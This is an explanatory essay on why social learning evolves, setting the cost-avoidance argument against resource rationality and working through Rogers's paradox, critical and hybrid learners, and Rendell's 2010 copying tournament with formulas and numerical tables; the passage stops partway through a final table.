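# The cost-avoidance argument for social learning and its relation to resource rationality

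## The two ideas and the analogy between them

Social learning is learning from what other individuals do, say or achieve. Asocial learning, which many authors call individual learning, is learning from one's own interactions with the world, mainly by trial and error. Most animals can learn alone, yet species as different as rats, pigeons and octopuses also learn from one another. Cultural evolution is the study of how learned behaviour spreads and changes in populations. For about forty years, the usual explanation of social learning in this field has been the cost-avoidance argument, which is that an animal that learns from others avoids some of the effort and danger of trial and error, and so survives and reproduces better.

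Resource rationality is the view, from cognitive science, that a mind uses whichever of its available strategies best balances expected reward against the cost of thinking. Several authors have recently combined it with the cost-avoidance argument and treated social learning as a resource-rational adaptation. The two ideas look similar because each concerns a creature that gives up some accuracy to save something. What it saves may differ, since the older cost-avoidance argument is mostly about hunger, poison and predators, while resource rationality is about the effort of thought.

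### What counts as learning from others

Social learning is usually defined broadly. *Social Learning Strategies*, a 2018 review by Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, defines it as any learning that is made easier by watching or interacting with another individual, or with something that individual has made or left behind. Imitation is one of many kinds. Young rats come to prefer a food after smelling it on the fur of other rats. A young monkey that follows its mother ends up where some foods are common and others rare, and may learn to eat much the same foods as she does without ever noticing what she eats.

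Both examples come from Boyd and Richerson's *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (1996). They use the term observational learning only when a young animal learns how to do something new by watching an older one do it. They call the monkey's case local enhancement, in which the mother's presence draws the infant to a place and the infant does the rest by trial and error. Social learning can therefore replace trial and error entirely or only shorten it. In the monkey's case, the infant still faces any risk involved in tasting. The individual from whom a social learner learns is called the demonstrator, whether or not the demonstration is intentional.

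### The cost-avoidance argument

Most authors trace the cost-avoidance argument to Boyd and Richerson (1985), whose *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* applied the mathematical methods of population biology to culture. Taylor-Davies (2026) writes in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* that trial and error uses energy even when nothing goes wrong, and sometimes exposes the learner to serious harm. A learner that draws on the experience of others needs less trial and error, and so gains a small advantage in fitness, meaning survival and reproduction.

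The original result was a little more specific. In their 1996 paper, Boyd and Richerson describe their earlier models as ones in which every individual already acquires behaviour from others, and what evolves is how much individuals go on to modify that behaviour by learning for themselves. Natural selection favours leaving the copied behaviour alone when individual learning is costly or prone to error and the environment varies, but not too much. If the environment changes very fast, what the previous generation knew is out of date, and if it hardly changes, there is little need to learn anything.

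The 1996 paper also contains a model in which the ability to learn socially is itself what evolves, and the inequality at the centre of it shows what the saving consists of. Suppose there is a useful skill, worth D in fitness. An individual learner discovers it with probability δ and pays a cost C_I for trying. A social learner looks at n members of the previous generation. If at least one of them has the skill, the social learner takes it over at a cost C_S; if none has it, the social learner has to try alone, on the same terms as everyone else. In each generation the environment changes with probability γ, and then the old skill is useless. Having the capacity for social learning at all costs a fixed amount K. Social learners then do better than individual learners, whatever the mix of the two in the population, when

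(1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) × (1 − γ) × [D(1 − δ) + C_I − C_S] > K

The first factor is the chance that at least one of the n individuals is skilled, in a population that has so far relied on individual learning. The second is the chance that the skill still works. The square bracket is the benefit of getting the skill from someone else. In it, C_I − C_S is the saving in cost, and D(1 − δ) is the gain from being more likely to end up with the skill at all. If lone learners seldom discover a skill, social learning can be advantageous even when copying costs as much as trying. Cost avoidance was therefore only one of two advantages of social learning in the work credited with the cost-avoidance argument.

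The standard illustration is a novice mushroom forager who cannot yet tell edible species from poisonous ones. Taylor-Davies credits it to a 2003 article by Kameda and Nakanishi. The novice could learn the difference by eating a little of everything, but might die first. Following an experienced forager is safer, and that forager may have learned by following somebody else.

Besides poisoning, Kendal and colleagues list several other costs: time, energy, predators that catch an animal while it is busy experimenting, and opportunity costs, which are the rewards the animal could have collected in the meantime. All of these are exploration costs, meaning they come from trying things out. Computational cost is the time, attention, memory or effort that thinking itself takes. A forager who bites into a death cap incurs a severe exploration cost but may have done no thinking at all.

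The reverse also happens. As evidence that individuals copy more when learning alone is costly, Kendal and colleagues cite, among other studies, an experiment in which people judged whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles. People chose to look at others' answers more often on the harder trials. Everything they needed was on the screen, so they had nothing to explore and no danger to avoid. The harder trials were presumably hard because the shape took more work to rotate mentally. Kendal and colleagues group this result with findings on bees, fish and monkeys, under the energy or time needed to solve a difficult task alone. That is reasonable in a review of when animals copy, but it combines two different costs.

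### Resource rationality

Under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. People systematically depart from this, and no brain could carry out the full calculation for many real problems. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that a rational strategy has to suit both the structure of the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it. This is the root of what later authors call bounded rationality. Simon's best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 considers seven gambles in turn. The second always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so this person takes it without looking at the other five.

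Simon's followers found many such shortcuts, or heuristics, but a list of shortcuts leaves open which one a given mind ought to use. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, supply a criterion, which they adapt from earlier work in computer science on the best program that a given machine can run. In slightly simplified notation it is

h* = argmax over h in H_B of { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] }

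H_B is the set of heuristics that brain B can execute, and E stands for an expected value. The first term is the expected utility of the outcome of using heuristic h. The second is the expected cost of running h, which depends on the time it takes (t_h), the mental resources it uses during that time (ρ) and the cost of those resources per unit of time (λ). The formula picks out the heuristic, among all those the brain can run, with the highest expected utility minus expected cost. Running a heuristic has a cost because attention used for one decision is not available for the next.

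Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and lifelong learning have mostly solved this equation beforehand, so that a person can simply use a good rule in the moment. This makes the idea easy to apply to animals and to old habits such as copying. They also relax the criterion for creatures that know their environment imperfectly, requiring only the best heuristic given the information obtained so far, whether through direct experience, indirect experience or evolutionary adaptation. They present resource rationality as a method for building models, and think it is too early to say how resource-rational people are.

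The comparison with social learning depends mainly on what the cost term includes. Lieder and Griffiths contrast their approach with that of the economist George Stigler, who in 1961 analysed how shoppers weigh the time it takes to visit more shops against the money a lower price would save. Stigler counted the cost of collecting information. Lieder and Griffiths also count the cost of thinking about it, which is higher for a shopper who imagines every situation in which they might use a product than for one who just compares price tags. When they review particular models, however, they also count money paid for information, the value of the decision-maker's time and the effort of paying attention, and they apply the same trade-off whatever the source of the cost.

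Resource rationality can be read widely, so that any cost of reaching a decision counts, or narrowly, so that only the cost of thinking does. The wide reading includes exploration costs, but it also makes the claim that social learning is resource-rational fairly easy to satisfy, since an analyst who can add costs freely can make nearly any behaviour look like a sensible trade-off. The narrow reading is the distinctive one. It places eating a poisonous mushroom in the first term of the formula, as a bad outcome, and ordinary expected utility theory is already enough to justify avoiding it.

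### The analogy, and who draws it

Trial and error tends to give more reliable knowledge than copying, but at a higher cost. A resource-rational agent accepts the less reliable strategy whenever the saving is larger than the expected loss. If natural selection favours resource-rational strategies, it should favour copying wherever learning alone is costly. Taylor-Davies calls the analogy a "structural resemblance" and limits it to the case where social information is noisier than first-hand experience. The limit is needed because, if copied knowledge were as good as one's own, copying would cost less without being less reliable, and there would be no trade-off.

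Taylor-Davies goes further and reasons that if social learning is resource-rational, it should be most useful to agents with little capacity to learn by themselves. This argument is about the learner's limits, whereas the cost-avoidance argument is about the dangers of learning alone. Poisonous mushrooms are dangerous to a clever forager and a dull one alike, so limited capacity and a dangerous environment are separate reasons to copy. They can occur together, as when a forager who cannot keep track of many features of a mushroom makes more mistakes and so eats more poisonous ones. But the analogy alone does not establish this link, which has to be shown in each case.

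The idea that copying saves thought is older than the recent papers. In *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012) relate the rules that animals and people use for copying, such as following the majority or the most successful individual, to Simon's bounded rationality. Citing the 1985 book, they start from the premise that information about the world is "costly to acquire and process". Simple copying rules reduce both costs, so selection should favour a collection of them, each suited to different circumstances.

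Their model then combines the two costs into a single number c, between 0 and 1, which multiplies an individual learner's chance of survival and covers sampling, processing and trial and error. An individual learner always finds the best behaviour, which raises fitness by a factor of 1 + b, so it ends up with (1 + b)c times its starting fitness. A learner that copies a random member of the previous generation ends up with 1 + qb times its starting fitness, where q is the proportion of that generation behaving in the best way. Copying gives higher fitness when 1 + qb is greater than (1 + b)c. This states the argument clearly, but the result would be the same whether c represented the risk of injury or the effort of thinking. A model of this kind can show that cost matters to the evolution of copying, but not that the cost of thinking does.

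Explicit references to resource rationality came later, and most were cautious. Taylor-Davies (2026) cites three papers as characterising social learning as a resource-rational adaptation. In one of them, *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025) write that the argument for social learning as a shortcut through difficult search "accords well with" resource-rational models of cognition. They suggest that social learning could be attractive where exhaustive exploration or deliberation is possible but takes a great deal of computation.

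The same paper gives the best reason for keeping the two costs separate. One way to learn from other people is to infer their goals from their behaviour and plan accordingly. This protects the learner from bad choices in a dangerous environment. But inferring goals typically means solving the original learning problem repeatedly, once for each guess about what the other person wants, so the learner explores less but computes more. Copying the behaviour directly takes little exploration or computation, but the copier can do no better than the person copied and has no guide in situations where that person has never been seen to act.

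In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024) describe a "potential resource-rational trade-off" in which social learning partly replaces individual exploration. They elsewhere describe that exploration as costly, so the saving they have in mind comes from exploring less.

The third paper, *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024), fits the description least well. Participants had to work out which of two planets they had landed on from the colours of the fish they caught and the judgments of two other players, one of whom might have been partly repeating the other. A careful reasoner would allow for the repetition, but a simpler model, in which the learner takes each judgment at face value, fitted most of the participants' inferences better. Fränken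 and colleagues call this naive method computationally efficient. They use the term resource-rational once, in their general discussion, where they write that elaborate reasoning about how one's peers think "seems unlikely to be resource rational in most circumstances". This claim is about how much to think about other people's opinions once one has them, and the experiments do not address the choice between learning from others and learning alone.

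Of the three papers, one finds a harmony between the two ideas, one finds a possible trade-off in exploration, and one applies the term "resource-rational" to a related problem. None claims outright that social learning evolved because it is resource-rational, and the analogy is a suggestion that still needs testing.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on which costs are counted. Suppose the right food is worth 10 and the wrong food nothing. Trial and error always finds the right food, but it costs 5 in illness and 1 in thinking. Copying finds the right food with probability q and costs 1, all of it in the mental effort of watching and remembering.

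| Costs counted | Trial and error | Copying | Copying wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness and thinking | 10 − 5 − 1 = 4 | 10q − 1 | q is above 0.5 |
| Thinking only | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10q − 1 | never |
| Illness only | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10q | q is above 0.5 |

When every cost is counted, a demonstrator who is right slightly more than half the time is worth copying. When only the cost of thinking is counted, copying ties if the demonstrator is infallible and does worse otherwise. As the last row shows, leaving out the cost of thinking changes nothing, because both strategies take the same amount of thought. A forager with these payoffs should therefore copy for reasons unrelated to limits on cognition.

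Copying is better when 10(1 − q), the expected loss from copying a mistake, is smaller than the illness avoided plus the difference in thinking costs. If trial and error were perfectly safe but took 4 units of thought, copying would be better when q is above 0.7, and the forager would be a resource-rational copier in the narrow sense. If a wrong copy also made the forager ill, with the same loss of 5, the original threshold of 0.5 would rise to two thirds. People who model social learning settle these details by assumption, and whether the analogy holds often depends on those assumptions.

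### Four questions for every case

The example leaves out much, including where q comes from. The answers to four questions show what a model or an experiment assumes about these omitted details.

1. Which cost does the learner save? It may be exploration, computation, both or neither. As the 1996 inequality shows, copying can also pay by giving access to skills that the learner would probably never have found.

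2. What does social learning itself cost? Modellers often set this to zero. McElreath and colleagues charge nothing for observing others, though in their model a learner who follows the majority has to sample three individuals, and they grant that for something like arrow-making, which takes time to pick up, watching three people closely could be expensive. Inferring other people's goals may cost more thought than it saves.

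3. Are the demonstrators as limited as the learner? A child who copies an adult can rely on someone who knows more. Among equals, whatever makes it hard for one of them to learn alone also makes the others worse to copy, so a smaller capacity raises the need for social information and lowers its quality at the same time. Taylor-Davies built the 2026 simulations to see which effect wins.

4. Does the gain go to the individual or to the population? Lieder and Griffiths define the best strategy for a single mind in a given environment. For a social learner the environment includes other learners, and the payoff from copying depends on how many of them copy too, which biologists call frequency dependence. In the food example q stays put however many foragers copy. In a real population it falls when too few individuals are still testing the food, and cheap copying can then spread without raising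 average fitness at all, a result known as Rogers's paradox.

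## Rogers's 1988 model and the learners built to escape its result

Rogers's paradox came out of a dispute over sociobiology, the attempt to explain social behaviour by natural selection. Some sociobiologists argued that culture must raise fitness on average, because selection would have removed the capacity for culture if it lowered fitness. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, tested that reasoning on an imaginary species, the snerdwump, whose members learn either from the environment or from one another.

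Rogers considered much the same exploration costs as the cost-avoidance argument does, but also pointed to a drawback of copying. A rat that copies an older rat's diet is poisoned less often but discovers no new foods.

### The model

The snerdwumps' environment is in state 0 or 1, and each snerdwump performs behaviour 0 or 1. A snerdwump has fitness w + b if its behaviour matches the state and w − b if it does not. In each generation something disturbs the environment with probability u. After a disturbance the two states are equally likely, so the state changes from one generation to the next with probability u/2.

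Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but finding it uses up a fraction c of the benefit. Their fitness is

w_I = w + b(1 − c)

A social learner copies one randomly chosen member of the previous generation. That member may also have copied somebody, and so on back to a snerdwump who learned the behaviour from the environment. If p is the share of social learners in the population, the chance that this happened τ generations ago is p^(τ−1) × (1 − p). The behaviour is certainly still right if nothing has disturbed the environment since, which has probability (1 − u)^τ. If there has been a disturbance, the behaviour is as likely to be wrong as right, and the possible gain of b cancels the possible loss of b. Adding up over all values of τ gives a geometric series. Copying may have a cost of its own, which Rogers treats as a fraction s of the benefit. The fitness of a social learner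 is then

w_S = w + b(1 − s)(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

This formula assumes that culture changes much faster than genes, so that the mix of right and wrong behaviour settles down before p has had time to move. Offspring inherit their parents' way of learning, and selection increases whichever type has the higher fitness. The population stops changing when w_S equals w_I, which happens at

p̂ = 1 − (1 − c)u / ((1 − u)(c − s))

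Both types survive as long as (1 − u)(1 − s) > 1 − c, which is the condition for the first social learner among individual learners to outperform them.

### What cheaper copying changes

Rogers illustrates the model with w = b = 1, c = 0.9, s = 0 and u = 0.8. Copying doesn't reduce fitness, but learning alone uses up nine tenths of the benefit, which leaves an individual learner with a fitness of 1.1. The first snerdwump to copy has a fitness of 1.2. If everybody copied, nobody would observe the environment, behaviour would be right only half the time, and fitness would be 1.0. The two types have equal fitness when social learners make up 5/9 of the population, and mean fitness is then 1.1, the same as before anyone copied.

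Now suppose that copying uses up 40 per cent of the benefit, so that s = 0.4. The share of social learners falls to 0.2, but mean fitness is still 1.1. Making copying cheaper therefore alters how many snerdwumps copy and has no effect on how well the population does. The rest of the accounts look like this:

| | No copying | Copying with s = 0.4 | Free copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of social learners | 0% | 20% | 56% |
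| Share behaving correctly | 100% | 92% | 75% |
| Average benefit from behaviour | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Average cost of learning | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Mean fitness | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

When copying is free, the average cost of learning falls from 0.90 to 0.40. But a quarter of the snerdwumps now behave wrongly, and their mistakes lower the average benefit by the same 0.50.

With u = 0.8 the state changes in two generations out of five, which is very fast, but the result also holds in a more stable environment. If u is 0.1 and copying has no cost, nearly 99 per cent of the population copies and the average cost of learning drops to about 0.01. Only 56 per cent behave correctly, little better than chance, and mean fitness is again 1.1.

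### Why the gain disappears, and what this does to the analogy

The result depends on two features of the model. An individual learner's fitness is the same whatever the others do, and selection moves the population to a point where both types have equal fitness. At that point, mean fitness must equal the individual learner's fitness, which was also the mean before anyone copied. Rogers notes that the exact shape of the copier's fitness curve does not matter, provided it starts above the individual learner's and falls steadily until it is below.

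The curve falls because of frequency dependence. As copiers become more common, they copy each other more often and snerdwumps who have recently checked the environment less often. Kameda and Nakanishi's *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?* compares this to free-riding, since the individual learner bears the whole cost of finding something out and everyone else can use the result. It also relates the effect to the producer–scrounger problem in bird flocks, where some birds look for food and others eat what they find. Similar effects appear in Taylor-Davies's 2026 simulations of learners with limited capacity.

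Rogers's model supports part of the cost-avoidance argument. Copying spreads among snerdwumps because it spares the copier a cost, and it would not spread if it cost as much as learning individually. But it does not follow that a species whose members copy is better off for it. Franz and Nunn (2009), in *Rapid evolution of social learning*, point out that biologists usually apply the word "adaptation" to differences between individuals, not between groups. In that sense, social learning is an adaptation even in Rogers's model.

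Resource rationality also concerns the individual, so the paradox does not contradict it. But the best strategy for an individual snerdwump depends on p. When nobody else copies, copying is better, with a fitness of 1.2 against 1.1 for learning alone. At p = 5/9 the two strategies are equally fit, so resource rationality favours neither. When 80 per cent of the population copies, a copier's fitness falls to about 1.05 and learning alone is better. Anyone who calls copying resource-rational therefore has to specify how many others are copying. Interpreting c as the effort of thought does not change these numbers.

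### Populations that evolve quickly

Rogers assumes that genes change too slowly to respond to any particular change in the environment. Franz and Nunn dropped this assumption and recalculated the share of each type in every generation. They also assumed infinitely many possible states, as an earlier extension of the model had, so that an outdated behaviour never becomes right again. Wrong behaviour brings no benefit in their version but causes a loss in Rogers's. They ran each combination of benefit, learning cost and rate of change for 200,000 generations and averaged the results over the second half.

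For many combinations, mean fitness was higher than in a population of individual learners. When the environment changes, most copied behaviour becomes useless, and individual learners multiply. As they fill the population with up-to-date behaviour, copiers regain the advantage and replace them. Costly individual learning is therefore common only when the population needs it. The gain was largest when the environment was fairly stable, correct behaviour brought a large benefit and individual learning had an intermediate cost. If that cost was very low, copying saved little, and if it was very high, individual learners recovered too slowly after a change.

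The gain depended heavily on b. It reached 120 per cent when correct behaviour multiplied fitness by eleven (b = 10), but it was at most about 15 per cent when correct behaviour doubled fitness (b = 1), and a fraction of 1 per cent when b = 0.1. Franz and Nunn argue that large benefits and stable environments are plausible for early humans, but acknowledge that these values are hard to assess.

They measure the gain by averaging fitness over generations, but a population's long-run growth depends on the product of its fitness in successive generations. In their model, selection multiplies the share of individual learners in each generation by their fitness divided by the population mean. If individual learners persist without help from mutation, the geometric mean of these factors has to be one in the long run, so the population cannot grow faster than individual learners would alone. Suppose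 an individual learner's fitness is 1.5. Two generations with mean fitness 1.25 and 1.8 average 1.525, yet they produce the same growth as two generations at 1.5. Mutation loosens this constraint. In the simulations, one birth in a million switches type, which brings individual learners back when selection has almost eliminated them. Some of the reported gain is therefore faster growth, and some comes only from greater fluctuation in mean fitness.

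### Copying from neighbours

In Rogers's model, an individual can copy anyone. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid, one to a cell. Individuals copied their immediate neighbours, and their offspring took over neighbouring cells. Social learners often spread through almost the entire population and lowered its mean fitness below that of a population of individual learners. When individuals could copy anyone and offspring could settle anywhere on the grid, the results were close to Rogers's.

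This happens at the borders between the two types. A copier next to an individual learner gets good information from it and does better than it does. Copiers in the interior of a block can copy only one another and do badly after the environment changes, but they have no individual learners next to them to replace them. The copiers' territory therefore keeps expanding at its edges even when copiers do worse on average. If an individual learner appears inside the block by mutation, its neighbours benefit from copying it and outcompete it. Restricting copying, but not reproduction, to neighbours made no difference in a uniform environment, so the effect depends on offspring staying close to their parents. In a version where survival depended on fitness, copiers reduced the size of the population and sometimes drove it extinct.

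Rendell and colleagues also found that simple copying raised mean fitness in mild environments, where there were few possible states or errors did little harm, if learning alone carried a large fitness penalty. In the uniform environment, this gain disappeared when they gave newborns a random behaviour instead of their parents' behaviour. The parents had survived selection, so the behaviour they passed on was usually good and others could benefit from copying it.

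Real populations fall between the rigid grid and Rogers's thoroughly mixed population. The grid results are a bigger problem for the analogy than the original paradox, because they show that a strategy benefiting each copier at the border can spread until nearly everyone is worse off.

### Learners who use both methods

Rogers listed several simplifications that might explain why human culture appears to be adaptive when snerdwump culture is not. Snerdwumps do not preferentially copy successful individuals, improve on what they copy, or choose how to learn according to the quality of the available information. According to Kameda and Nakanishi, Boyd and Richerson concluded in their 1995 article *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* that Rogers was right provided that the only benefit of social learning is the cost it saves the copier. Copying can have other benefits, and in a 2010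 computer tournament it was advantageous even when it was no less costly than learning alone. Rendell and colleagues credit the 1995 article with showing that mean fitness can also rise if individuals switch between learning alone and copying.

Kameda and Nakanishi looked for this effect in the laboratory. They asked 300 Japanese students to guess, over 60 rounds, which of two nests a rabbit was hiding in. The rabbit moved in a fifth of the rounds, and each correct guess earned 30 yen. Players could consult a "rabbit-search-machine" whose information by itself led to the right answer 67 per cent of the time. It was free for some players and cost others 15 yen a round. Some students played alone, while others played in groups of six and saw, at no charge, what three other members had guessed in the previous round.

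Where the machine cost money, fewer group members than solitary players used it, and the gap grew as the game went on. The frequency-dependence argument predicts this free-riding. On average, though, group members earned more than solitary players, contrary to Rogers's result. Their guesses were no more accurate overall, so those who had to pay for the machine probably gained mainly by buying less information. But participants could copy in one round and search in the next, which a snerdwump cannot do. In the same article's computer simulations, populations able to switch selectively also had higher mean fitness than populations without copying, over a broad range of conditions.

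### The critical social learner

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposed the critical social learner, which copies first and learns alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. This rule resembles Simon's satisficing.

Rogers's numbers can be used to estimate the gain if copying a behaviour and checking it perfectly do not reduce fitness. In a population of critical social learners, everyone ends up with the right behaviour, so a copy made in the next generation is right unless the state has changed. The chance that it is right is 1 − u/2, or 0.6. The 40 per cent of learners whose copies are wrong then learn alone, which reduces their fitness by 0.9. Everyone receives the full benefit, and mean fitness is 1 + 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.64, compared with 1.1 for individual learners. A simple copier in this population would have a fitness of only 1.2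 and could not spread.

Critical social learners avoid the paradox because they pass on behaviour that is at least as good as what they copied, so the quality of information does not fall as they become more common, and can even rise. In *Model 18*, a tutorial that rebuilds both models as computer simulations, individual learning lowers fitness by 0.2 and succeeds only half the time, and the environment changes in one generation out of ten. Under these rules, individual learners have an expected fitness of 1.3, a lone critical social learner among them would have about 1.6, and a whole population of critical social learners would average about 1.9. When the simulation was run, critical social learners took over almost the entire population.

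The figure of 1.64 makes sense only if a failed check leaves many other possibilities open, as it does in the version by Enquist and colleagues, which has infinitely many states. In a world with only two behaviours, learning that one is wrong reveals that the other is right, so with a free check nobody would ever incur the 0.9. Checking must also involve less effort or risk than finding the answer. A forager who copies another's choice of mushroom but can check it only by eating it still faces the danger that copying was supposed to avoid.

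Checking is also less useful in a stable world. With Rogers's original numbers, critical social learners do better than simple copiers as long as a check costs less than 0.44. With u = 0.1 the limit is 0.055, because nearly every copy is right and the check is usually wasted. Franz and Nunn set the cost of checking at a tenth of the benefit and found that critical social learners became common only when the rate of environmental change and the cost of learning alone were both intermediate. Simple copiers did better in stable environments, and individual learners did better in very unstable ones. Enquist and colleagues are more optimistic, finding that critical social learning always beats simple copying, and that it resists invasion by other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying costs much more than learning alone.

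The order in which a learner tries the two methods matters too. Enquist and colleagues also considered a conditional social learner, who tries learning alone first and copies only if that fails. Rendell and colleagues compared the two on their grid. If a wrong copy is worth no more than a random guess, their inequality for when copying first is better comes down to

(chance that copying succeeds) / (cost of copying) > (chance that learning alone succeeds) / (cost of learning alone)

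A learner should therefore start with the method that has the better chance of success for its cost, a rule that is resource-rational in the wide sense. In the simulations, copying first usually became better when learning alone cost about ten times as much as copying. Where conditions differed from place to place, a neighbour's behaviour was less likely to suit the learner's cell, and learning alone first was better over a wider range of costs.

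### Specialised hybrid learners

In Rogers's model any learner who pays the cost finds the right answer, so nothing corresponds to a limited mind. Kharratzadeh, Montrey and colleagues (2015), in *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, introduced such a limit. Their learners face two separate problems, each with n possible states and n behaviours, and each problem changes independently with probability u per generation. A right answer to either is worth b, and each problem that a learner tackles alone costs c, which is now a fixed amount and not a fraction of b. Learners have one unit of attention to divide between the problems. One who gives a problem the share a of that attention solves it with probability

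1/n + a(n − 1)/n

Full attention guarantees the right answer, and no attention leaves the learner guessing.

Of the four types of learner, one learns both problems alone, one copies both, and two hybrid types learn one problem alone and copy the other. Pure individual learners have an average fitness of b(n + 1)/n − 2c however they divide their attention, because they lose as much accuracy on one problem as they gain on the other. Specialising doesn't help them because they don't copy the answer to the problem they neglect. A hybrid can give full attention to one problem and copy the other from a random member of the population. If half the population specialises in each problem, the hybrids' average fitness is 2b/(1 + u) − c.

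With five states, b = 1, c = 0.2 and u = 0.2, pure individual learners have a fitness of 0.8 and hybrids about 1.47. Of this difference, 0.2 comes from tackling one problem instead of two, and the remaining 0.47 or so comes from using attention better. With c = 0, hybrids would still be ahead, 1.67 to 1.2. If attention were unlimited, so that a learner could solve both problems with certainty, with c still 0.2 per problem, pure individual learners would have a fitness of 1.6 and outperform the hybrids. In this example, then, copying is worthwhile because attention is limited.

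More generally, Kharratzadeh and colleagues predict that selection will favour hybrids over pure individual learners even when individual learning is free, provided u is below (n − 1)/(n + 1). This threshold is one third for two states and two thirds for five. Having more states favours hybrids because an uninformed guess is less likely to be right.

They tested these predictions in simulated populations of up to 300 agents. Each agent had one gene for its way of learning each problem and another for how it divided its attention. Simple copiers did best when the environment was stable and the benefit of a right answer was small relative to the cost of learning. Pure individual learners did best when change was fast and the benefit was relatively large, and hybrids did best in between. As the number of states rose from two to five, hybrids came to do best in some conditions that had favored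 pure individual learners. In every setting that Kharratzadeh and colleagues report, mean fitness was higher than their formula gives for a population of individual learners. The advantage was greatest in stable environments with low ratios of benefit to cost.

This is closer to resource rationality in the narrow sense than anything in Rogers's model. In Lieder and Griffiths's terms, the attention limit restricts which strategies a brain can run but does not add to the cost of running them. The people copied are as limited as the copier, but on different problems, so each can be a reliable source on one problem. Kharratzadeh and colleagues take the idea from skill pools, groups of foraging birds in which individuals specialise in looking for different foods.

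The model assumes that copying takes no attention. If learners had to watch a specialist closely to pick up a skill, they would have less attention left for their own problem, and the gain would shrink. The benefit also depends on being able to reach specialists in the other problem. Kharratzadeh, Montrey and colleagues (2017) later found in *Specialized hybrid learners resolve Rogers' paradox* that spatial or social constraints hinder the evolution of hybrids, and that a further strategy they call complementary copying can reduce this effect.

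## Copying that pays without being cheaper

Rogers assumes that individual learners always find the right behaviour, as do McElreath and colleagues, so in their models a simple copier can gain only by avoiding some of the effort and risk of learning. But real trial and error often finds only a mediocre behaviour, and copying might then help by leading to a better one.

### A tournament with one price for all learning

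*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) describes a computer tournament with a €10,000 prize for the best strategy for learning in a changing world. The task was a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Here the options were 100 behaviours, and players could learn their payoffs by trying them or by watching others. The payoffs came from an exponential distribution, so most were low and a few were high. In every round, each payoff had a small chance of changing to a new value from the same distribution.

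A population of 100 agents lived in this world. They started life knowing nothing, and each chose one of three moves per round:

- Innovate taught the agent a random behaviour that it did not yet know, along with its exact payoff. This was asocial learning.
- Observe showed the agent a behaviour that somebody else was performing in that round, with a noisy estimate of its payoff. This was social learning.
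- Exploit performed a behaviour that the agent already knew and earned its payoff.

Only Exploit earned a payoff, so Innovate and Observe had the same cost, which was the payoff the agent missed by not exploiting in that round. But Observe was less reliable. In the first stage of the tournament, one copy in twenty went wrong and gave the agent a random behaviour instead of the one it observed. An observer could also waste the move by seeing a behaviour it already knew.

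Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in any round, so it lived for 50 rounds on average, which was too short to try everything. When an agent died, those with the highest average lifetime payoffs were the most likely to produce its replacement, which normally inherited its parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500 rounds of a 10,000-round simulation.

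The organisers received 104 entries. Each entry first competed against every other in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under a wide range of conditions. Most theory predicted that a mixture of learning alone and copying would win. In a 2012 model by McElreath and colleagues, learners who mix the two also replace those who only do one when the environment changes over time. But the strongest entries in the tournament almost always chose Observe when they learned. The organisers had not expected this, and most entrants probably had not either, since their entries varied widely in how often they copied.

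Successful strategies also spent little time learning. Agents earned nothing while they were learning, and strategies that sometimes waited a long time before their first Exploit move tended to do badly. The best strategies exploited for long stretches and returned to learning when payoffs dropped, which was a sign that the environment had changed.

### How the winner worked

The winner of both stages was *discountmachine*, entered by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. At least 95 per cent of its learning moves were Observe. It and the runner-up, which copied just as heavily, estimated the present value of a remembered behaviour as

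w_exp = w(1 − p)^i + w_mean(1 − (1 − p)^i)

Here w is the payoff the agent remembers, i is the number of rounds since it learned that payoff, p is its estimate of the chance that a payoff changes in any one round, and w_mean is its estimate of the average payoff of all behaviours. The factor (1 − p)^i is the probability that the payoff has not changed since. Suppose an agent remembers a payoff of 10 from 20 rounds ago, and the average is 2. If payoffs change once in 100 rounds, the expected payoff is still about 8.5. If they change once in 10 rounds, it is about 3, and the agent may do better to learn something new.

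*Discountmachine* was also the only finalist to weigh the future payoffs it could expect from learning now against those from exploiting now. This is close to what Lieder and Griffiths mean by a resource-rational choice, except that the scarce resource is time rather than computation. The organisers did not penalise agents for computation, so designers could make their strategies as elaborate as they liked, and the tournament cannot show that copying saves thought.

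To test whether copying explained the win, the organisers rewrote *discountmachine* so that it learned only by Innovate. This version came last among the ten finalists. When it played against the original, it could not establish itself unless payoffs had at least a 50 per cent chance of changing each round.

### Demonstrators as filters

Copying won even though 53 per cent of Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent no new behaviour, mostly because it already knew the one it saw. Rendell attributes this success to demonstrators usually performing the behaviour with the highest payoff among those they know. A copier therefore usually gets a behaviour already selected for its payoff, whereas Innovate draws from all the behaviours the agent does not know, most of which are poor. The organisers confirmed this with simulations in which copiers could not benefit from this selection and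 social learning did poorly.

The size of the advantage follows from the exponential distribution. If the average payoff is 1, the best of k independent draws pays on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For a demonstrator that found its behaviours by Innovate and has up-to-date information, this gives:

| Behaviours the demonstrator knows | Average payoff of the best one | Chance that a random new behaviour pays more than this average |
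|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 22% |
| 5 | 2.28 | 10% |
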